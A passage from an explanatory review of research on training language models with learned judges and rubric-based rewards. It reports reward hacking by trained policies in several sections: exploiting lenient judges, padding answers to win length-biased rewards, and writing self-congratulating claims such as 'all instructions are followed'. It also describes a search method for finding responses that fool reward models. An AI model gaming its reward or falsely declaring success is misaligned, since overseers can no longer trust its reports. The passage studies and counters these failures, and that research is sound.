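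Their remedy credits a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it says more than the question does, and the sources support it. It also compares sentences with each other instead of assigning one advantage to the whole answer. This matters because ordinary GRPO barely separates good sentences from bad ones in the same answer. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it made 72.0% of the copied ones more likely, compared with 75.5% of the well-supported original ones.

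Across 20 pairings of model and test collection, training with the new reward typically cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported sentences. Yet two language models that compared whole answers rated the results on a par with the untrained model's. They did not prefer any of the other trained policies to the untrained model. A well-supported answer can presumably still miss what the reader wanted, which this reward doesn't measure.

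### Who writes the criteria?

A list of required claims could check for it, if the list is right. Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics came from RubricHub, where language models write the criteria from reference answers. That may partly explain why so little of the weight penalised errors, because a model can easily turn a good answer into a list of things to include, but a good answer contains few examples of what to avoid. HealthBench's physicians put more weight on what a response should avoid, but two collections are too few to show that machine authorship caused the difference.

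RubricBench measures the quality of machine-written rubrics more directly. For each prompt, experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items without seeing the responses, so they couldn't tailor the items to them. A senior reviewer then merged two independent versions of each rubric. Judges designed to work with rubrics chose the better response about 58% of the time with model-written rubrics, and their accuracy was about 27 percentage points higher with the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues also found that extra computation kept helping with the human rubrics but soon stopped helping with the machine-written ones.

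The models did well at turning explicit instructions into criteria, but they more often missed requirements that the prompt left unstated. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible paths even if nobody asks for them. A model can also invent a criterion that no expert would include. Even if the judge's verdicts are perfect, a missing criterion leaves the policy with no reward for something the reader needs, and an invented one teaches it to add material nobody wanted.

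The 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be on everyday prompts, because the researchers selected pairs in which a polished but worse response was likely to mislead a judge. The people who wrote the rubrics may also share the tastes of those who chose the better response. The researchers tested how well a rubric helps a judge choose between two finished responses, but did not train a policy on it. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a stronger judge will make up for a weak rubric.

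In their survey, Chen and colleagues likewise separate whether a rubric is well constructed from whether a judge applies it faithfully, and they list reliable rubric generation as an open problem. They define a good rubric by four properties: explicit criteria, a clear structure, independent parts, and items that a judge can verify. The scurvy rubric at the start of this section has all four, but it still fails because none of them requires the criteria to cover everything that matters.

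### Separating support from truth

Even when the list of required claims is complete, the rest of the response needs some check. A support check can miss errors there, because a sentence can follow its source and still be false. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, give the example of a model that is asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The retrieved document correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication but doesn't give the year of writing. The model answers that he wrote it in 1949, but by their account he wrote it in 1948.

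They trained a judge to decide whether the documents support each sentence, then reason about what that implies, and only then decide whether the sentence is correct. Annotators had labelled 93,322 sentences from answers to real search queries in the same two steps. The judge first learned from these examples and then trained further on a reward with separate parts for the two verdicts:

r = c + 0.5 f

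Here c scores the judge's verdict on correctness, and f scores its verdict on faithfulness. About 87% of the sentences were correct, so the researchers added a reward for catching errors. Without that reward, this further training made the judge worse at finding incorrect sentences.

The finished judge was better than the alternatives but still weak. Its F1 score for incorrect sentences was 0.345, compared with 0.319 for a judge trained on correctness labels alone. A judge that called every sentence incorrect would have scored about 0.22. The finished judge picked out the worst of about four answers to a query 37% of the time.

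Ma and colleagues nevertheless got useful results when they trained a policy with it. They noticed that a short answer can be entirely correct but tell the reader very little, so they combined the correctness verdicts with a second model's preference between whole answers. The policy was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1 graded its answers to 94 difficult search queries and 100 questions from CRUD, a public Chinese collection.

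| Reward | Search: fully correct answers | Search: correct sentences | CRUD: fully correct answers | CRUD: correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
| Preference only | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Correctness only | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

The combined reward did best on every measure in the table, and GPT-4.1 rated its answers the most useful in both tests. Rewarding correctness alone made almost no difference on the difficult search queries. One test had fewer than 100 questions and the other had 100, so differences of a few answers could be due to chance, but the gain from 66 to 86 on CRUD is too large to dismiss easily. The reward contained no required claims, so only the preference model could discourage answers that were correct but left out what the reader needed.

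## When does a learned judge give a useful training signal?

Training against a learned judge can fail in many ways, but in most published experiments the policy scores higher after training. How much of the improvement can be attributed to the judge depends on who graded the final answers and what the policy would have learned from a different reward.

### Rubrics compared with a single overall rating

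Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric written for each prompt gives a better reward than a judge's overall impression. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini scored 16 responses to each prompt. The runs differed in what the judge had to go on:

- only the prompt and the response, which it rated from 1 to 10
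- the same, plus a reference answer for comparison
- a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise
- the rubric for that prompt

On a 1,000-prompt sample of HealthBench, the policy trained on overall ratings scored 0.2489 and the best policy trained with rubrics scored 0.3194. Scale AI, where the researchers work, describes this as a 28% relative gain, and the paper now reports a gain of up to 31%.

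GPT-4o mini, the training judge, also graded the final answers. It used physicians' criteria instead of the training rubrics, but a policy that had learned to exploit its leniency would still have benefited. The multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, where the relative gain was 7%, is a more independent check because a program can usually read off the chosen option. Mahmoud and colleagues also raised HealthBench scores when they trained with the same judge and graded with GPT-4.1. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

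The overall rating is also a weak baseline. In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
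| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer but no rubric gave about two thirds of the total gain. A rubric written without a reference answer did about equally well, and combining the two did best. In a separate comparison, leaving out the criteria that penalise faults did not change the score (37.2% either way). Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write such criteria badly, because writing them well requires predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

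### Rubrics that separate excellent answers from good ones

As a policy improves, its judge has to choose between answers that are all fairly good. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among these answers matter most. They start from a standard result about the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

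Here π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of writing response y, r(y) is the response's reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Suppose the rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The best-scored tenth of responses then ends up with about 63% of the probability and the worst-scored tenth with less than 0.01%, so mistakes about poor responses hardly matter as long as those responses still score low.

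The calculation assumes that equally good responses always get the same reward, which isn't true of real judges. For example, a judge that credits any mention of lemon juice gives different rewards to two equally incomplete answers if only one mentions it.

To judge the best responses more accurately, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare two strong answers and add criteria that distinguished them. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the response to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. The table gives the results for medical prompts. "Wins" is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

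| Training | Wins | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair of better answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined with four pairs of better, more varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The final grader was close to the training judge here too. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won, so the rubrics may have rewarded qualities that GPT-4.1 already favours when grading. This can't fully explain the wins, because GPT-4.1 also wrote the initial rubrics, and training with those did no better than supervised fine-tuning. Training with the refined rubrics also raised scores on HealthBench's physician-written criteria.

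In longer runs with the initial rubrics, the win rate began to fall after about 60 steps, although the reward kept rising. With the most refined rubrics, the decline began after about 160 steps. Refinement delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Judgments based on the refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's on only 47.9% of pairs of stronger answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

### A small reward model and human readers

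A small reward model can be useful. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built PrefBERT, which has 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and a response and returns a score between 0 and 1. It learned from 19,000 examples rated for quality from 1 to 5.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on general questions, using PrefBERT as the reward model. In other runs, they replaced PrefBERT with GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model that is about 20 times larger than PrefBERT and does not use a reference answer, or with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference. GPT-4 rated the trained models on the whole test set, and people rated them on 150 prompts.

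| Reward | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | People's rating (1–5) | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |

GPT-4 rated the first two trained policies equally, but people rated one of them well below the untrained model. GRM-Llama-3B had rewarded length so strongly that its policy reached the maximum response length by step 60. GPT-4 apparently also scored long answers higher, so it missed the problem even though it had supplied none of the rewards. A developer therefore needs a final grader with different weaknesses from the training judge, and using a different model doesn't guarantee that.

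The evidence from human ratings for PrefBERT is modest. Four of the researchers did the rating, and although they didn't see the models' names, they might have recognised the PrefBERT policy by its heavy formatting. The policy's published average score of 3.36 is lower than its score on each of the three question sets (3.5 to 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. PrefBERT rates the whole response, so its scores don't show whether it detects a missing claim.

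### Would a random reward have worked as well?

None of these studies included a run with random rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed why such a run is needed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
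| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A researcher who tested only a new learned judge and found a 20-point gain might have credited the judge, even though rewards assigned at random would have produced a slightly larger gain. The effect depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the uninformative rewards, and some got worse.

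Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit the Qwen model already had. It often reasoned by writing Python code, which it couldn't run, and its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even with uninformative rewards. In a later revision, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could do this. GRPO limits how much each update can change a token's probability, and this limit, called clipping, can favour what the model already tends to write. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper bound of 1.08, which it can never reach because a probability can't exceed 1, but a rare token can easily reach its upper bound. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's output is.

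*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes unreliable results of this kind to test problems leaking into the model's earlier training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training brings out memorised answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many such gains look large because the untrained model was tested with a poor prompt. In Shao and colleagues' own results, rewards other than correct answers changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. This fits the memorisation account but doesn't rule out the others.

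Training with a random reward gives the baseline that a judge must beat. Training with an answer key gives the upper limit, because it shows how much the same policy could have learned from correct verdicts. Both runs have to use the same policy, prompts and training settings as the judge's run, and an independent grader has to mark all the results. Comparing two learned rewards, as Gunjal and colleagues did, also controls for the effects of training itself, but it shows only which reward is better.

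### A judge compared with random rewards and an answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) included all of these controls in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, a decision model with about 26 billion parameters. Given a mathematics problem and a response, but not the answer key, the judge returns the probability that the final answer is correct.

They corrected this probability in two ways. Because the order of the options can bias a model, the judge answered once with "correct" listed first and once with "incorrect" first, and they averaged the results. They then calibrated the average p, so that about 80% of the responses scored 0.8 would be correct:

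reward = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

Fitting a and b to 1,024 labelled responses from other models gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. With these values, a raw probability of 0.8 becomes a reward of about 0.71. Both a and b stayed fixed during training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 problems. One comparison run used the model FuturixAI had built its judge from as a log-probability judge, with the same question and corrections. Answer keys determined all final scores.

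| Reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Problems solved at least once in four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 85.8% |
| Log-probability judge | 75.5% | 88.4% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 89.2% |

The random reward had almost no effect on this policy, so most of the 4.65-point gain came from the judge's signal. The policy trained with the judge scored about the same as the one trained on the answer key. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so training with the judge could still have missed more than a third of the possible gain.

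The benefit of the decision model over the log-probability judge is less certain, with a difference of 1.3 points and an interval from −0.5 to +3.1. The decision model was clearly the better judge. Across the 25,600 responses in each run, its scores differed from the true rate of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the log-probability judge. When only one of eight responses was correct, it ranked that response highest 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3%. But in 57% of groups the responses were all correct or all incorrect, so better ranking could help in fewer than half of the updates.

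Agnihotri and Kapoor also looked for reward hacking by comparing the judge's average reward with the policy's true accuracy, measured against the answer key. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the accuracy throughout training. Responses grew by about a quarter, but they also did so when the answer key supplied the reward, which suggests that the policy was learning to reason at greater length rather than to exploit the judge.

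The judge did less well on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new policies for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 75.3% with the answer key and to 74.1% with the judge alone. The interval for the difference between the judge and the answer key includes zero, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge (19.6% compared with 23.0%), and Agnihotri and Kapoor treat the shortfall as real.

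They blame the judge's overconfidence. On average, it gave answers a 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Its two calibration numbers came from a mixture of easier and harder problems and didn't suit a set where most answers were wrong. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than under the answer key, which gives 1 and 0.

The margin is small partly because of overconfidence and partly because, in this experiment, a wrong answer also earned partial credit for the steps before its first error. If the judge gives a wrong answer a 0.2 chance of being correct and places the first error halfway through, the reward is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.4, and half of that is partial credit. Partial credit did no visible harm, though. A policy trained on the answer key plus partial credit for wrong answers reached 75.7%, the best result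 of the three. This supports the view that the judge's unreliable probabilities caused the shortfall.

Each reward had only one run, with one small policy, and all the training was on mathematics. The judge was also about 15 times larger than the policy, and the method might help less with a policy as capable as its judge. For required claims, a random reward would be just as easy to test, but measuring the ceiling would take a lot of work because people would have to mark the criteria for thousands of responses. A judge of required claims does have an easier task in one respect, because the criterion specifies what to look for, whereas this judge had to work out whether an answer was right.

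### Why accuracy on a benchmark predicts training results poorly

Developers can rarely train a policy with every candidate judge, so they usually choose one by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses. *R-Align* (2026) shows that this method can fail badly. It compares two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks and were each used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on general questions, science, code and instruction following.

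*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap" and presents a benchmark that tracks training results more closely than earlier ones. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. In training, results also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling doesn't change the model that writes the responses, so the reward model keeps scoring the kind of text it was tested on.

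The spread of rewards also matters. The 8-billion-parameter probe described earlier was the most accurate judge on its test set but trained the weakest policy, possibly because its rewards barely differed within a group.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per pairing. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These figures depend on a separate reward model, whose scores stood in for the true quality of the responses. Tests with a different stand-in and with a GPT model as grader showed similar trends.

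### Harmless and harmful errors

Shang and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy predicts poorly because it counts every mistake equally. In a simplified model of training, where each possible answer is independent of the others, an answer's score inside the policy changes at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

The policy converts these scores into probabilities, so an answer becomes more common only if its score rises more than the scores of other answers. The effect of an error therefore depends on how often the policy writes the answer and whether the answer's reward is above average.

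Suppose a policy answers the scurvy question in three ways. A complete answer should get a reward of 1, a topic-only answer should get 0.05 for meeting one minor criterion, and an off-topic answer should get 0. Judge A swaps the rewards of the two poor answers. Judge B ranks all three correctly but gives the topic-only answer far too high a reward.

| Answer | Starting probability | Judge A's reward | Change under A | Judge B's reward | Change under B |
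|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.05 | 1 | +0.047 | 1 | +0.024 |
| Topic only | 0.60 | 0 | −0.041 | 0.8 | +0.162 |
| Off topic | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.006 | 0 | −0.186 |

Judge A's error is harmless because both poor answers score below its average reward of 0.07. Training therefore discourages both, and the complete answer gains about as much as it would with correct rewards (+0.046). Judge B has perfect ranking accuracy, but the topic-only answer gains nearly seven times as much as the complete one. The complete answer even becomes less likely at first, because probability shifts from it to the topic-only answer.

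Judge B's error would hardly matter with a different starting policy. If the complete answer started at a probability of 0.60 and the topic-only answer at 0.05, their changes would be +0.216 and +0.008.

Some reward errors can speed up training. In one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, the correct rewards were 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre answer and −1 for all others. With these rewards, the policy first settled on the mediocre answer and took a long time to leave it. When they wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy went directly to the best one. The rarer the best answer was at the start, the more time the error saved.

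Every weighted rubric gives partial credit, which can help or hinder training. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two formatting requirements. They gave either half the reward for each requirement or a reward only for meeting both. When one requirement was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that one under partial credit, but it learned both under the stricter reward. In some other cases, partial credit worked and the stricter reward failed. The tendency to learn only the easier requirement could help explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy learned to add disclaimers much faster than it learned to state specific claims.

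This theory and the argument in *Chasing the Tail* seem to disagree about which errors matter most because they address different questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate where training would end if it reached the best possible balance, while Shang and colleagues study how training gets there. If a policy has settled on mediocre answers and almost never writes better ones, a judge that ranks the best answers perfectly is of little use to it.

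Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust ranking accuracy, ignoring mistakes in which the wrongly preferred response still gets a below-average reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, but the correlation remained weak. Their simplified model leaves out how training on one answer changes the probability of similar ones.

### Reward models that depend on wording

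A reward model can also do well on a benchmark and then misjudge the same content in different words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found this problem in implicit reward models, which take the reward from how probable a language model finds the response:

r = β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π is a model trained on preferences between responses, and π_ref is the same model before that training. An explicit reward model instead applies a linear function to a language model's hidden state, like a probe, but its training also changes the language model.

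Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models on the same preferences. The implicit models were usually less accurate on new responses of the same sort and on paraphrased or translated ones. They did as well or better on mathematics and code, which neither kind had trained on. The implicit models' weakness is therefore more with new wording than with new subjects.

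Razin and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised valid routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one, so it could judge solutions without being able to write them. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the cause is wording instead. Training an implicit model to reward one response may leave the reward for a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it, because the paraphrase consists of different tokens.

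With required claims, this would cause false negatives. An implicit model that had learned to reward "Lind's trial found citrus fruit effective" might give a low reward to "the two who ate oranges and lemons got better". Log-probability judges don't have this weakness, because they use the probability of "Yes" rather than the probability of the response itself. Razin and colleagues found that such judges behave like explicit reward models.

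## What makes a judge harder to fool?

The most direct remedy for a weak judge is a stronger one. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs, a stronger judge greatly reduced undeserved credit but did not eliminate it, and strong judges are expensive when a training run needs hundreds of thousands of verdicts. Other researchers have retrained the judge, changed how its verdicts are converted into a reward, combined two judges, or given people more of the work. Most of them tested their remedies on something other than required claims, so applying their results here involves some guesswork.

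### Training the judge

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained a judge to decide whether responses meet instruction-following criteria, such as whether a list of hikes runs from shortest to longest. Human annotators judged a set of responses against each criterion and gave a short reason for each verdict. The researchers then fine-tuned the open model Llama 4 Maverick in two stages. It first learned to imitate the annotators' reasons and verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. It then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, writing its own reasons and earning a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that matched the annotators'.

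| Judge | F1 score against human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained as a judge | 0.515 |
| After imitating annotators | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 0.723 |

The training brought a poor judge level with a good one, but a score of 0.728 still leaves many wrong verdicts.

He et al. then used the fine-tuned judge to train another copy of Maverick. The share of test prompts on which this policy met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, as graded by o3-mini. They don't report this score for a policy trained with the judge before fine-tuning, but they do compare the two policies on one example, in which a user asked for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with just five exclamation points. The policy trained with the original judge wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points, and then rewrote the whole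 text several times. The one trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote a single clean invitation, but used ten exclamation points.

Early in experiments by He and colleagues, policies also learned to declare their own success, with phrases such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires it to be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. When asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, a policy without these criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, whereas with them it wrote only five jokes. They say this fully solved the problem, but they give an example as evidence, not counts.

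Their reward probably made the two criteria unusually powerful. A response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one sentence of self-praise could reduce its reward to 0. In a weighted sum, the response would lose only that criterion's share of the reward. The strict reward also produced a better policy than a reward for the fraction of criteria met (58.1% compared with 53.6%), but the test counted only responses that met every criterion, which favours the strict reward. Another limitation is that developers can write criteria only against tricks that someone has already noticed.

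In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) look for unnoticed ways to fool reward models. Their method, REFORM, works on reward models that give each response a single score and should score the response people preferred above the one they rejected. To find bad responses with high scores, they start from a language model trained to write the kind of response people reject. At each step, the search considers that model's most likely next tokens and picks one that the reward model scores highly and that keeps the text fluent. A similar search with a well-behaved model finds good responses that get low scores. They add both kinds of response to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the reward model.

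Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only 5% of the original pairs, which made the training set about 10% larger. They then tested the retrained reward models on responses with added padding or with harmful words repeated, misspelled or capitalised. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they had before retraining, although the results for capitalisation were slightly worse. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or about three and nine pairs out of 512. They don't claim that the result is robust in general, since the search can't find every failure and doesn't explain the ones it finds.

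For required claims, a similar search could look for responses that a judge credits even though they never state the result of Lind's trial. It would be hard to make sure the result is missing, because a model told to leave it out might express it in other words. If that response were labeled as missing the result, a judge retrained on it would learn to reject good paraphrases, so people would probably have to check the labels.

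A bad rubric can also make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two responses using a model-written rubric. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the other, so some of this difference follows from the definition of "good".

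Their remedy teaches the judge to recognise such rubrics. For each pair with a known preference, a model writes 16 rubrics, and the researchers measure how each one changes the judge's margin:

m = log P(preferred response) − log P(other response)

A rubric is helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than without a rubric, and misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller than without one. Suppose the judge gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 is helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the margin shrinks but the judge still chooses correctly.

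The judge then trains by reinforcement learning to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to pick the better response. When it labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without that rubric. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. With a weaker base model, the trained judge did slightly worse than the ordinary one when most rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones. Leaving the misleading examples out of training lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 83.5% to 80.7%, a larger drop than any other change caused.

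A judge of required claims can't ignore the criterion in this way, because the criterion is what it has to check. A developer could still use the idea before training to find criteria that a person should rewrite. It would not help when the criterion is sound but the response only seems to meet it.

### Changing the reward

If a criterion is always in the reward, a policy can exploit the judge's weakness on it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that their rewards are comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

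Suppose one response leads its group's average by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead vanishes half the time, and the second only one time in 16. In general, if f is the share of criteria removed, w is a criterion's weight and d is the difference between the response's verdict and the group's average verdict, dropout gives the lead a variance of

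f(1 − f) × Σ w²d²

Dropout has the largest effect when a response's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. It should therefore slow general improvement less than it slows the learning of a trick that satisfies one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the independent grader. The table shows Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B on medical and science benchmarks outside the training data. "Late" scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

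| Criteria removed at each step | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the late decline but didn't stop it. In science, the policy trained on the full rubric peaked about 10 points above the dropout policies' later scores. A developer who can tell when to stop, for example from the self-internalization gap, would gain more from stopping early than from dropout.

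The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. Removing half the criteria raised its late score from 23.2 to 26.2 in the first run, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is much larger than the difference between those two runs.

Dropout helped most with criteria about the content of a response. At the end of the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, the independent grader marked 44.0% of the criteria on awareness of the patient's context as met when dropout removed half the criteria, compared with 31.3% without dropout. For criteria on communication, the shares were almost the same. This is encouraging for judging required claims, which also concern content.

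Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria require the same thing and each has an even chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the published comparisons, but the 2.8 comes from the medical policy, whose two runs with ordinary dropout differed by 3.1 points. With both runs of each method included, the gain for that policy is about 0.9 points.

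Dropout also seems poorly suited to a mistake that the judge makes on every criterion. If the judge always gives credit for claims hedged with "some writers say", a policy that hedges every claim this way will get undeserved credit whichever half of the rubric remains.

*RLAC* (2025) replaces the fixed list of criteria with a second language model, the critic. The critic reads a response from the policy and names one probable error, and an external validator checks whether the error is there. If it is, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the policy earns 0. If not, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep training, so the critic has to find new errors as the policy stops making old ones. The reasoning is that a response is free of errors exactly when its worst point passes the check, so a critic that always found the worst point would make the other checks unnecessary.

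One test used short biographies, and the validator was a program that checks facts against Wikipedia. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
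| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic achieved about the same accuracy as exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. Two further tests on a smaller model show that this result depends on the validator's verdicts and on continuing to train the critic. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts was 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. When they stopped training the critic, the share was 0.825, partly because the policy stated less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept training. By the end, about 81% of the frozen critic's objections failed the validator's check, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's, which suggests that the policy had learned to avoid the few errors the frozen critic looked for.

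A critic could object to false statements that a list of required claims doesn't cover, such as that scurvy spreads from one sailor to another. It is less clear how a critic would help decide whether a response expresses a required claim. It could object that the response never gives the result of Lind's trial, but a validator would still have to check that objection. If the validator is the same lenient judge, it will reject the objection and the policy will keep its undeserved credit.

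### Combining judges

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two training judges are better than one by training Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science prompts. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, so the results don't concern verdicts on single criteria.

They first weighted each judge by its confidence. For this, they took the probability the judge gave to each rating from 1 to 5 and calculated the average rating and its variance. The judge's weight was

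c = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, and the other assigns equal probability to 1 and 5. The first has a weight of 1. The second has an average rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a weight of 0.2. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2, or about 3.8, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

They also removed responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. In the medical runs, this meant a disagreement of more than 30% of the rating scale. The training program replaced such a response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. This made the response's advantage zero, so training didn't make it more or less likely.

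| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same, with disagreements removed | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, with disagreements removed | 0.364 |

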